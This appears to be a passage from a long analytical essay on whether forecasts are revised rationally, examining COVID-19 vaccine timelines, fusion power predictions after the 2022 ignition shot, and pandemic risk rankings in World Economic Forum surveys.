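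On 25 November, traders were also giving a 16% chance of a resolution before 2027, which was only 37 days away. Mowshowitz thinks that is too high. At a steady rate, a 50% chance by the end of 2027 implies about a 6% chance in those 37 days. The 16% figure makes more sense if traders suspected that a company already had a proof it had not announced, as Anthropic did for four days in November.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December. If it stays open until New Year, the 50% should fall to about 40%, because the 16% chance of a resolution by then will be gone (0.34/0.84 ≈ 0.40). This would happen even if both prices were right, so a fall of that size would not show that the November jump was an overreaction.

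## COVID-19 vaccine forecasts in 2020

In spring 2020, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters when the United States would distribute enough doses of an approved COVID-19 vaccine for 25 million people. On 25 May, they gave a 9% chance of this happening by 31 March 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). They put the chance above 70% by early September and at 98% in December. The United States distributed the doses about two months before 31 March.

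This forecast has a known outcome, unlike most forecasts about AI. It also concerned a specific event by a fixed date, so the rule that a rational forecast should stay the same on average applies to it directly. Good Judgment kept the same deadline and used its own network of forecasters throughout, so changes in wording or respondents probably explain little of the rise.

### From 5% to 98%

Reports of the starting figure differ slightly. Saloni Dattani, a doctoral student who also made forecasts, wrote in UnHerd (2020) that the average chance in May was 5%, though in an earlier UnHerd article, that August, she had dated the same figure to late April. The 5% and the 9% can both be right if the forecast rose during May, which it probably did. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that on 18 May the superforecasters gave a 51% chance that the doses would not be out before April 2022. A week later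 they gave 37%.

Dattani also reported the August and December figures in the table below. The July and September figures come from Krauskopf's 2020 Reuters article, *COVID-19 vaccine verdicts loom as next big market risk*.

| Date | Event | Chance of doses for 25 million people by 31 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2020 | The first human trials have begun | 5% |
| 25 May | | 9% |
| Early July | | under 20% |
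| Mid-July | Moderna reports that its vaccine produced antibodies in early tests | |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin phase 3, the large trials that test whether a vaccine prevents disease | |
| August | AstraZeneca has almost finished recruiting for its phase 3 trial | 49% |
| Early September | AstraZeneca pauses its trials after a participant falls seriously ill | above 70%, then falling |
| 22 September | AstraZeneca has resumed its trials in three countries but not in the United States | 54% |
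| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine is about 90% effective | |
| Early December | The UK authorises Pfizer's vaccine on the 2nd and gives the first dose on the 8th | 98% |
| 10–11 December | Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) back Pfizer's vaccine, and the FDA authorises it for emergency use | |
| 21 December | The European Union approves Pfizer's vaccine | |
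| Around the end of January 2021 | The United States has distributed 50 million doses | 100% |

The last date is an estimate that uses the rules Good Judgment wrote for two later questions of the same kind. Those rules counted emergency authorisation as approval and required two doses per person for a two-dose vaccine, so 25 million people needed 50 million doses. Fortune (2021) reported that the United States had distributed 29.4 million by 8 January, and The BMJ reported later deliveries of 8.6 million a week.

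### How much of the rise came before Pfizer's result

Pfizer's announcement was the year's most famous vaccine news, and Economics Observatory's *How has the news of a vaccine affected world stock markets?* describes how stock markets around the world surged that day. But seven weeks before the announcement, the superforecasters' forecast had already risen from 5% to 54%, 49 of the 93 percentage points it would gain by December. At its peak in early September, it had been at least 65 points above the initial 5%.

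However, the later part of the rise was larger when measured in odds. Going from 5% to 54% takes a likelihood ratio of about 22, and going from 54% to 98% takes about 42. The later news therefore had to be somewhat stronger evidence than the earlier news, though it included both Pfizer's result and the UK's authorisation.

The summer's rise followed less famous events. *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?* (Kahn, 2020) reports that on Hypermind, a play-money prediction market, the chance of FDA approval in 2020 rose from less than one in five to just under one in three within two days of Moderna's July results. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. A modest ratio seems about right, because the results came from a small number of people and showed only that the vaccine produced antibodies.

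By August, Dattani explained in UnHerd, forecasters had also learned that the virus was still spreading widely and that companies were recruiting trial participants in the worst-hit places. In a phase 3 trial, researchers give some participants the vaccine and others a placebo, then compare how many in each group fall ill. If the virus had died down, too few people would have caught it for researchers to see a difference. Early trials had also made it unlikely that the vaccines would fail to trigger an immune response or would often cause serious side effects. All of this was directly relevant to whether a vaccine would arrive on time.

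Metaculus forecasts of vaccination rose after Pfizer's announcement on 9 November. Metaculus' *Will a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine candidate that has demonstrated an efficacy rate >75%* (2020) asked whether 10 million people would receive a vaccine with that efficacy by 1 March 2021. The forecast was 27% when the question closed on 30 October. By 13 November, the median forecast date for this milestone was February 2021, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting COVID-19*, which implies a probability of roughly 50% or more by 1 March. The increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at least 2.7, which is small for a result that had nearly settled whether a vaccine could be so effective. The milestone was reached in time, so there is no sign that forecasters overreacted.

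The fall in September looks more like an overreaction. Good Judgment dates the superforecasters' growing pessimism to 8 September, around the time AstraZeneca paused its trials. The drop from 70% to 54% halved the odds, so if the pause caused all of it, forecasters treated the pause as twice as likely if the doses were going to be late as if they were going to be on time. But the pause followed one participant's illness, which was weak evidence about the other vaccines, and companies had more than half a dozen vaccines in late-stage trials. Krauskopf reported that investors hardly reacted at first.

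A basket of health-related stocks fell about five percentage points on 21 September, and a commentary on Good Judgment's site interpreted this as the market catching up with the superforecasters. In hindsight, both had moved in the wrong direction. Some fall was still reasonable, because AstraZeneca's US trial remained on hold and nobody yet knew whether any of the vaccines worked.

### The excess-movement test on a single forecast

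By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, a 5% forecast starts with an uncertainty of 0.0475, and its squared revisions should add up to that on average. The path in Dattani's December article, with the outcome added, is 5%, 70%, 98% and 100%. Its total movement is:

0.65² + 0.28² + 0.02² = 0.4225 + 0.0784 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.50

This total is more than ten times the initial uncertainty, but it is almost no evidence about whether the superforecasters were rational. Any forecast that starts at 5% and comes true must rise 95 points. If it does so in three revisions, the total is at least 0.30, the value for three equal steps. Keeping the total down to the initial uncertainty of 0.0475 would take at least nineteen revisions, and nineteen would be enough only if each raised the forecast by five points.

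Forecasts for events that don't happen make up the difference. Suppose a perfectly rational forecaster gives each of 280 events a 5% chance. Bad news soon rules out 260 of them, and the forecaster raises the chance of each of the other 20 to 70%. Of those 20, 14 happen. The forecaster was right on average at both stages, since 14 is 5% of 280 and 70% of 20.

| Path | Number of forecasts | Movement of each |
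|---|---|---|
| 5%, 0% | 260 | 0.0025 |
| 5%, 70%, 100% | 14 | 0.5125 |
| 5%, 70%, 0% | 6 | 0.9125 |

The 280 forecasts moved by exactly 0.0475 on average, but the forecast for each of the 14 successes moved more than ten times as much, as the vaccine forecast did. To test the superforecasters properly, we would also need their forecasts for unlikely events that never happened.

The total also depends on how many forecast readings it includes. Adding the figures for 25 May, early July, August and 22 September reduces it from 0.50 to about 0.36, treating "under 20%" as 20% and "above 70%" as 70%. Splitting a large change into smaller steps lowers the sum of squares by more than the September drop raises it.

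### What vaccine specialists expected

Vaccine experts were also too pessimistic, like the superforecasters, who were generalists. Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed 28 vaccine experts in late June and early July 2020 for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020). They found them through a vaccinologist's contacts and by looking up who had written review articles in leading medical journals. The experts had worked with vaccines for a median of 25 years, and 20 of the 28 were based in Canada.

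Each expert gave a soonest date, a best guess and a latest date for three milestones. McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* lists their typical answers.

| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 participants reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk in the US or Canada can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
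| The general public in the US or Canada can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021, when all US adults became eligible |

All three milestones came before the soonest date that the typical expert gave. The median expert also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial in the United States or Canada would fail to show that the vaccine worked. Pfizer's final efficacy figure was 95%.

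Even a 40% chance that the first trial would fail left a good chance of getting a vaccine from another company. If five vaccines each had a 40% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the chance that all five would fail was only 1%. The real risk was higher because several vaccines targeted the same part of the virus and could have failed together.

McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) took the number of vaccine candidates into account in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They asked 16 experts how long each stage of development would take and how likely vaccines were to pass it, then used the answers in a model that simulated thousands of possible futures. In October 2020, the model put the chance that a major regulator would approve a vaccine at less than 2% by the end of 2020, 50% by the end of April 2021, and 85% by the end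 of 2021.

These estimates excluded emergency authorisation, but McDonnell and colleagues counted approval with conditions, which the European Union gave Pfizer's vaccine on 21 December. Their model put the chance of approval in 2020 below 2%, yet approval came within three months. The model also predicted that there would be enough doses for the world's 50 million medical staff in late 2021 or early 2022. The United States alone would have distributed that many by about March 2021 at the 10 million doses a week that its government promised from early February.

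*Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, by McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, describes a smaller panel that made forecasts every month from June to September. It included 10 specialists and 11 people from the top 1% of Metaculus forecasters. The panel's median date for the first US or European approval, including emergency authorisation, moved from May 2021 in the June forecast to April 2021 in the July forecast. The panel then forecast US emergency authorisation separately, giving February 2021 in August and January 2021 in September. The change of question may account for part of the shift between July and August.

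The panel was more pessimistic about how well the vaccines would work. In June, it gave a 12% chance that any vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December. In August, its median forecast was 50% efficacy for the first vaccine with emergency authorisation. McAndrew and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the specialists and the trained forecasters.

### Authorised, distributed and available

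Forecasts of "a vaccine" referred to several events, and their predicted dates could move in opposite directions. Between August and September, the panel's date for US emergency authorisation moved 26 days earlier, while its date for full US approval moved 109 days later, from July to October 2021. The forecasters may have thought there would be less pressure to grant full approval quickly once a vaccine had emergency authorisation.

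The forecasters were about right on the gap between the two dates. In September, their median forecasts were 285 days apart. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the actual dates as 10 December 2020 and 23 August 2021, which are 256 days apart. Someone who followed only the forecasts for ordinary approval would have thought forecasters were becoming more pessimistic, while they were becoming more confident that people would soon get a vaccine.

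Bloomberg Businessweek described the superforecasters' 9% as the chance of a "widely available" vaccine, but the forecast was about distributing doses for 25 million people, only about 8% of the US population. That is closer to supplying those at highest risk than to supplying the general public, so the 9% can't be compared directly with the vaccine experts' forecast of autumn 2021 for public availability. Shipping a dose also didn't mean that someone had received it. By 28 February 2021, fewer than 50 million people in the United States had received at least one dose, according to Good Judgment Open's *How many people in the U.S. will have received one or more* (2021).

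### Why the first forecasts were too late

Many forecasters probably anchored on how long earlier vaccines had taken, meaning that they started from that number and adjusted it too little. In 2020, scientists wrote in The Conversation that a vaccine typically takes at least ten years to get through clinical trials, and concluded that one would probably come too late to make a substantial difference to the pandemic. Dattani suspected that the superforecasters had anchored on vaccine development in "peacetime", and McAndrew and colleagues suggested much the same about their own panel.

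The ten-year figure from past vaccines combines the time that trials need with delays that money and urgency can remove. In 2020, governments paid for vaccines in advance, companies ran trial phases in parallel, and the virus was common enough for phase 3 trials to get results quickly. None of this made a given vaccine more likely to work, so a forecaster could have kept the usual failure rate while greatly shortening the timetable.

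McDonnell and colleagues gave their experts historical success rates and development times before asking for forecasts. They reasoned that people are more accurate when they adjust an existing number than when they produce a new one, but this method risks anchoring experts to the numbers they are given. They also showed the last eight experts the average and range of the first eight experts' answers, which may have made the group look more united than it was.

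Dattani also blamed experts who played down hopes of an early vaccine to manage public expectations. That explanation is weaker because some of the most prominent people were optimistic. In late May, Anthony Fauci, the head of the US infectious-disease institute, said there was a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year. Law (2020) reported in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* that the superforecaster Steve Roth respected Fauci but still expected a vaccine in mid-2021. The vaccine experts surveyed by Kane and colleagues were also less optimistic than US officials.

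Forecasters may have distrusted optimistic predictions too much. McDonnell and colleagues point out that governments and vaccine companies had strong incentives to show progress, so some distrust was reasonable. Investors also had reasons to hope for a vaccine, but the wealth manager Pictet's estimate of an 80% chance of one by the end of 2020 was closer to the outcome than Hypermind's one in three.

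### Whether forecasters should have foreseen the good news

In August, Dattani defended the superforecasters' large revisions as a "feature" of forecasting, because a vaccine becomes more likely to succeed each time it passes a stage. That explains why the forecast rose, but not why it started at 5%. In December, she asked in UnHerd whether the superforecasters should have predicted that the virus would keep spreading and that the trials would go well.

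Under the martingale rule, if 49% was right in August, 5% could have been right in April only if the chance of news as good as the summer's was at most about 10% (0.05/0.49). If that chance had been 50%, the April forecast should have been at least about 25%, even if bad news over the summer would have ruled out the vaccine completely.

In April, the chance of the summer's news was probably higher than one in ten. The virus was already widespread, and there was no strong reason to expect it to disappear from every country with a trial. Scientists also knew that most patients recovered by clearing the infection, that the virus mutated fairly slowly and that animal vaccines existed for other coronaviruses. COVID-19 vaccines were therefore likely to produce an immune response in early trials.

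The superforecasters' main mistake was probably starting too low in the spring, and most of their summer rise was a reasonable response to evidence. The best defence of the low forecast is that several things had to go right together. If continued spread, good early results and a prompt start to phase 3 each had a 60% chance and were independent, the chance of all three was only 22%. But even that would have justified a forecast of at least 11% in April. Each step also looks more certain in hindsight than it did then, but Dattani recalls telling friends in May that emergency authorisation was likely by the end of the year.

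## Fusion power forecasts and the 2022 ignition result

COVID-19 vaccines arrived sooner than most forecasters expected, but fusion power has already missed many old forecasts. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun, and no power plant runs on it yet. According to an old joke, fusion is always 30 years away. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* found an account from the 1960s that put it 50 years away and a 1986 conference panel that put it 25 to 30 years away, which in both cases meant the 2010s.

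A rational forecaster could keep the median date for fusion power 30 years away by giving it the same 2.3% chance of arriving in each coming year if it has not arrived already. But the forecaster would have to believe that decades of research had brought fusion power no closer.

### Whether the joke is true

Shutaro Takeda of Kyoto University and two colleagues tested the joke in a 2023 review of 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They recorded how many years away each publication put fusion power, then fitted a curve to those estimates. The table shows the curve's values for the first plant to send electricity to the grid.

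| Year | Years until first electricity | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The joke that fusion is always the same number of years away does not fit the last decade, when the expected wait fell by ten years and the forecast date stayed at 2040. Over the full thirty years, however, the wait fell by only a year and a half, and the date moved 28 years later. The expected wait for the first commercial plant followed a similar path, peaking at 53 years in 2001.

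The 1992 figure is the least reliable, because only seven of the 45 publications appeared before 2000. The same curve extended back to 1986 would put fusion about nine years away, compared with the conference panel's 25 to 30 years, though the panel may have meant commercial power. If scientists in 1992 expected to wait nearer 30 years, the joke was accurate until the 2010s.

Takeda and his colleagues searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and followed up references. They acknowledge that the search was not systematic and may have missed publications. It also probably favoured writers who had in mind the joke that fusion is always years away. The team included magazine articles as well as research papers, and counted a quoted forecast as the view of whoever quoted it. When a writer didn't specify whether a forecast was for first electricity or commercial power, they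 judged from context. Takeda has a stake in the subject as a co-founder of the company Kyoto Fusioneering.

The review's text also appears to swap two figures. It gives the linear trend as −0.43 years per year for first electricity and −0.25 for commercial plants, but in the next sentence, the wait shrinks by 2.5 years a decade for first electricity and 4.3 for commercial plants.

### What the ignition shot showed

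The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had tried to achieve ignition for over a decade. It succeeded on 5 December 2022, as Cartlidge (2023) describes in *National Ignition Facility's ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion*. Researchers fired 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, whose walls gave off X-rays. The X-rays crushed a peppercorn-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fused. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, about 1.5 times as much.

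The 2022 ignition shot was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser delivered to the target, which removed any doubt that this was possible. But the laser drew about 400 megajoules of electricity to deliver its 2 megajoules, so the fusion energy was less than 1% of the electricity used.

Riccardo Betti, a physicist at the University of Rochester, told Cartlidge that modern lasers could be up to 20% efficient. If a plant with such a laser turned 40% of its heat into electricity, fusion would have to release 12.5 times the energy the laser delivers just to keep the laser running (1/(0.2 × 0.4) = 12.5). Betti thought this multiple would have to be at least 50 to 100 to leave enough electricity to sell. The laser would also have to fire several times a second instead of about once a day, and each target would have to cost tens of cents instead of hundreds of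 thousands of dollars.

Scientists acknowledged all this at the time. One said at the announcement that "many, many steps" remained before the method could be an energy source, according to a transcript from Rev (2022). AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022) called practical power from it "a distant prospect".

The success did not greatly surprise insiders either. Simulations before the shot had given it a slightly better than 50% chance of breaking even, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre. For anyone who trusted the simulations, success could at most double the probability of fusion power by 2035, and only if failure would have ruled it out. Failure would not have done so, because most fusion companies don't use lasers.

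Outside forecasters had also thought success might come soon. On Metaculus, 138 people answered *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (Mati_Roy, 2020), and their median date was March 2024. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2022 to April 2028, so the December 2022 shot was early but within the expected range. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" eleven days after the shot, so no forecaster received a score.

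### What fusion companies expected

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has asked companies every year since 2021 when the first fusion plant anywhere will deliver electricity to the grid. The companies have a reason to give early dates, because investors want to know when they will be paid. If that bias stays about the same from year to year, the answers can still show whether expectations moved.

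| Survey | Companies surveyed | Expect first plant by 2035 | Expect it by about 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | not reported | 71% (2030s only) |
| 2022 | 33 | 18 companies | 93% |
| 2023 | 43 | 25 of 40 (63%) | 88% |
| 2024 | 45 | 26 of 37 (70%) | 89% |
| 2025 | 53 | 24 of 45 (53%) | 84% |
| 2026 | 56 | not reported | 71% |

The 2021 and 2022 shares come from the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *New survey of fusion energy companies throws spotlight on important growing industry* (2021) and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (2022). The association collected its 2023 answers between April and June, a few months after ignition.

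Holland, chief executive of the Fusion Industry Association, reported "increasing optimism on timescales" in *The Global Fusion Industry*. The number of companies expecting a plant by 2035 had risen from 18 to 25. But the association's *The global fusion industry in 2023* (2023) attributes part of the rise to a higher response rate, and 13 of the companies surveyed were new. If the newcomers were as optimistic as the other companies, about eight of them would have given a date of 2035 or earlier, more than the whole increase of seven.

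The share of companies hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The 93% for 2022 can't be a share of all 33 companies, because 30 of 33 is 91% and 31 of 33 is 94%. It does fit a group of 27 to 30 companies, and 18 companies would be 60% to 67% of that group, compared with 63% in 2023.

Ignition may have encouraged some companies even though it didn't move the total. Longview Fusion Energy Systems, founded by former Livermore scientists, announced its existence on the day Livermore reported the result, and promised electricity by 2035. The head of First Light, a British company that uses a similar fuel capsule, told Cartlidge that the result "massively de-risks our system". But only nine of the 43 companies in the 2023 survey described their method as inertial confinement, NIF's approach. Twenty-one used magnetic fields to hold the fuel, so they had less reason to change their dates.

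### ITER's delay

In summer 2024, ITER, a huge international fusion experiment under construction in France, delayed the start of full operations by four years to 2039, according to AIP's *After Latest ITER Delay, Senators Quiz Fusion Experts over Commercial Reactor Timelines* (2024). In that year's industry survey, the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2024* (2024), Holland wrote, "We have not seen timelines slip." The survey came out in July, so most companies had probably answered before the news of ITER's delay.

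In the next survey, the share of companies expecting a plant by 2035 fell from 70% to 53%. Spencer Jones (2025) reported in *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* that the number choosing 2036 to 2040 doubled from seven to 14.

The number of companies giving a date after 2035 rose by ten from 2024. New entrants could account for much of this, since eight more companies answered the question. But three of four newcomers that Spencer Jones describes planned to have pilot plants by about 2032, so some established companies had probably become less optimistic.

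It is harder to say whether ITER's delay was the reason. ITER will not generate electricity for the grid, and many companies are building smaller machines of different designs, so the delay was only weak evidence about their plans. A year had also passed without a fusion plant, which alone could justify moving a date about a year later, enough to change a company's forecast from 2035 to 2036.

The share of companies expecting to deliver their own power by 2035 rose from 71% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 31 companies expected to do so by 2035, yet only 24 expected any company to. The association explains that different companies answered the two questions. That is possible only if at least seven of the eight companies that skipped the question about the first plant were among the 31. It seems more likely that some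 companies gave their official target when asked about their own plant and a franker guess when asked about the industry.

In July 2026, the share of companies expecting a plant by the end of the 2030s was down to 71%, after a year in which the industry raised a record $4.48 billion. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) still described the timeline as unchanged. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reported that confidence had grown since 2021, but did not account for the higher figures in between. Even the comparison with 2021 is doubtful, because that year's figure, also 71%, may leave out companies that expected a plant before 2030.

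The association probably left companies that skipped the question about dates out of its 2026 figure of 71%. It evidently did so for the question about funding, which 67% of respondents in 2026 named as a major short-term challenge, because no whole number of companies out of 56 rounds to 67%. If the 2026 figure instead counted companies that skipped the question as not expecting a plant, the comparable 2025 figure would be 72% (38 of 53) rather than 84%, and the fall would almost disappear.

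### The dispute over the 2030s

Forecasters outside the industry expect a longer wait. In late 2025, according to a list beside Mati_Roy's ignition question, the Metaculus median for a reactor that produces at least as much energy as it draws from the grid was October 2043. The median for a private fusion company's first annual profit was October 2046, and forecasters did not expect fusion to supply 0.1% of the world's energy until 2051. Only 32 people had answered the reactor question. The figures also can't show whether ignition changed anyone's mind, because they come from a single date almost three years later.

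John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, is even more sceptical. In April 2024, he said "predictions of commercial fusion by 2030 or 2035 really are hype", according to the Belfer Center's *Is Fusion Commercialization in Sight?* (2024). He would bet against economically competitive fusion before 2050.

Holdren argues that no experiment has come close to true breakeven, where fusion could generate as much electricity as the whole facility uses. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), he examines the best result from JET, a European machine that used magnetic fields. In late 2023, it produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds. That could have generated about 7 megawatts of electricity, about a seventieth of the roughly 500 megawatts the machine drew. NIF's record had risen to 8.6 megajoules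 by April 2025, but Holdren calculates that even this could have supplied only about an eightieth of the electricity used.

Fusion power would still face engineering problems after breakeven. Fusion of deuterium and tritium releases fast neutrons that weaken a reactor's structure and make it radioactive. Tritium is very rare in nature, so a plant would have to make its own and keep almost all of it from escaping. Holdren thinks these problems are not much easier than breakeven, which has taken 70 years so far. He says he hasn't followed the field closely since 2017, before most of the private money arrived.

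Those who expect plants in the 2030s mostly mean pilot plants. Troy Carter, a physicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Cartlidge in 2023 that companies could build them in about a decade if the US government spent roughly $500 million more a year on supporting research. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is "confident" that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). But he expects it to need about ten years of testing, with a commercial reactor around mid-century. Cowley and Holdren disagree less than they seem to, because Cowley is talking about the first working plant and Holdren about one that can compete on price.

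The main disagreement is with companies that promise to sell power within a few years. Helion Energy says it will supply Microsoft in 2028. Bob Mumgaard, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, expects to reach the grid in the early 2030s. In IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026), he warns against "the fallacy that the past is prologue", arguing that better computing, AI and materials have sped up the work. Vaccine forecasters made a similar mistake in 2020 by relying on how long earlier vaccines had taken. But vaccine developers could save years by running familiar steps in parallel, while fusion companies still have to show that some of the steps work.

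In 2023, Mumgaard's company planned to have SPARC, its demonstration machine, running in 2025 and its first power plant finished in the early 2030s. By September 2026, it was still completing SPARC but had not changed the power plant's date. Either the company had left several years to spare between the two, or it is not adjusting its forecast for the plant to reflect its own progress.

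## Pandemic forecasts before and after COVID-19

Every year the World Economic Forum asks business leaders, officials and academics to rate a list of global risks. Infectious diseases ranked tenth in its January 2020 report. A year later they ranked first by impact in *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021). By 2025 they ranked 27th of the 33 risks rated for the next two years.

Salience alone could have produced this rise and fall, but so could close attention to the evidence, because the danger from infectious disease over the following two years was much higher in 2020 than in 2025.

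### Infectious disease in the Global Risks Perception Survey

| Report | What respondents rated | Place of infectious diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Impact | 1st |
| 2015 | Impact | 2nd |
| 2020 | Impact | 10th |
| 2021 | Impact over ten years | 1st |
| 2021 | Likelihood over ten years | 4th |
| 2025 | Severity over two years | 27th |
| 2026 | Severity over two years | 27th |
| 2026 | Severity over ten years | 22nd |

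The 2006 and 2020 rankings come from Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change*, and the 2015 ranking comes from GARP's *World Economic Forum pandemic is one risk among many*. GARP, an association of risk managers, reported that infectious diseases were not in the top ten in 2020. The fourth-place ranking by likelihood comes from *Contagious diseases, climate change 'key global risks'*.

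The questions changed between 2021 and 2025. For the 2021 report, respondents gave each risk two scores from 1 to 5, one for its likelihood over ten years and one for the damage it would do. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), they gave a single score from 1 to 7 for "likely impact (severity)" over two years, and another over ten. Someone who thinks a pandemic is unlikely but would be devastating would have scored it high for impact under the old method, but might score it lower under the new one because it is unlikely.

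The respondents changed too. The survey is a repeated cross-section, with just over 650 respondents for the 2021 report and 1,302 for the 2026 report. The Forum also changed the list of risks, adding misinformation in its 2022–23 survey. Misinformation soon topped the two-year ranking, which pushed other risks down even if nobody had changed their mind about them.

### Forgetting or a real fall in risk

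In the survey for the 2021 report, 58% of respondents said infectious diseases would become a critical threat to the world within two years. COVID-19 had killed more than two million people by the time the report came out, so the figure is surprisingly low. Once most people had some immunity, the two-year risk fell, and a sensible respondent would have lowered their answer.

Other risks on the two-year list also follow current conditions. Inflation was seventh in the 2024 report, 29th in 2025 and 21st in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation, which covers sanctions and tariffs, rose from ninth in the 2025 report to first in the 2026 report, after a year of trade disputes.

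The ten-year ratings are a better test of forgetting, because the end of one pandemic is little evidence about whether another will start in the 2030s. A respondent who understood this would have returned to about their pre-pandemic rating, or a little above it if they had learned from COVID-19 how much damage a new virus can do. Infectious diseases ranked tenth by impact in 2020 and 22nd by ten-year severity in 2026. The change of method may explain much of this drop. Vaccines also arrived faster in 2020 than most forecasters expected, which is a good reason to expect less harm from the next pandemic. The low rank in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that people have forgotten.

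The earlier peaks make forgetting more plausible. Infectious diseases ranked first in 2006, when H5N1 bird flu was spreading from Asia into Europe, and second in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with sick people, so that epidemic was poor evidence of the damage a fast-spreading respiratory virus would do worldwide. If the 2015 respondents had learned something lasting about infectious disease, the risk probably would not have dropped to tenth by January 2020, just before COVID-19 spread around the world.

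In its *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), the World Economic Forum came close to describing the availability heuristic in its own results. Respondents chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis that year. Armed conflict rose from eighth place to first, with 23% of the answers, and the Forum wrote that current wars made it "nearly impossible not to think about such events". Armed conflict was also a reasonable choice, since the wars were already under way. And it had not been a leading two-year risk in the autumn 2022 survey, months after Russia invaded Ukraine, so being in the news is not always enough to make a risk rank highly.

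### How much one more pandemic should change a long-run rate

Researchers can also estimate pandemic risk by counting past pandemics. Fear does not affect the count, which gives a rough idea of how far a long-run estimate should move after another pandemic.

Suppose a century's record contains three pandemics, like the influenza ones of 1918, 1957 and 1968. The estimated rate is 3 in 100, or 3% a year. If another pandemic begins the following year, the estimate becomes 4 in 101, or 3.96%. The estimated chance of at least one pandemic in the next ten years rises from 26% to 33%.

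That is a noticeable increase, but it would hardly justify moving pandemics from the middle of a list of risks to the top. It fades slowly. After five quiet years the estimate is 4 in 106, or 3.8%, and it takes about 32 quiet years to return to 3%. Someone whose worry disappears within five years therefore needs a reason other than the record, such as the end of the pandemic that was under way.

This way of updating also obeys the martingale rule, because the forecast has a 3% chance of rising to 3.96% and a 97% chance of falling to 3 in 101, or 2.97%, which average out to the original 3%.

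Three pandemics are a very small sample, though. The usual 95% range for that count is 0.6 to 8.8 pandemics a century, so the increase from a fourth is small compared with the existing uncertainty. Choices about what to count matter just as much. Including the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 adds one, as COVID-19 does, while starting the count in 1920 removes the deadliest of the three influenza pandemics.

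The calculation also assumes that the rate never changes. If travel, farming or laboratory work has made pandemics more frequent, the older records are out of date and a new pandemic should count for more. An expert who raised their estimate by more than a third after COVID-19 might have reasoned this way.

The historical record contains hardly any disasters much worse than COVID-19, so their frequency is hard to estimate by counting past cases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the probability that a natural pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a median of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for biological-risk experts. These estimates do not suggest panic, even though COVID-19 was still recent. But nobody had asked the same people before the pandemic, so we cannot tell whether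 it changed their forecasts.

### Forecasts of COVID-19's size

If a vivid event makes people exaggerate a danger, forecasts from the first wave of COVID-19 should have been too high. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the United Kingdom, almost all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts, recruited on social media, were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. For each of four quantities, participants gave a best guess of its value at the end of the year and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing it.

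| Quantity by the end of 2020 | Laypeople's median | Experts' median | Outcome | Experts whose 75% range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 20,000 | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| UK infections | 250,000 | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 50 | 10 | 4.55 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 40 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% |

The experts were more accurate than the laypeople on every question, but UK deaths were more than double the experts' median forecast. Their ranges were also much too narrow. If the experts had judged their own uncertainty well, about 75% of their ranges would have contained the outcome, but at best 57% did. For laypeople, the figure was between 8% and 20%. All the outcomes except deaths are estimates based on an October 2020 calculation of the infection fatality rate.

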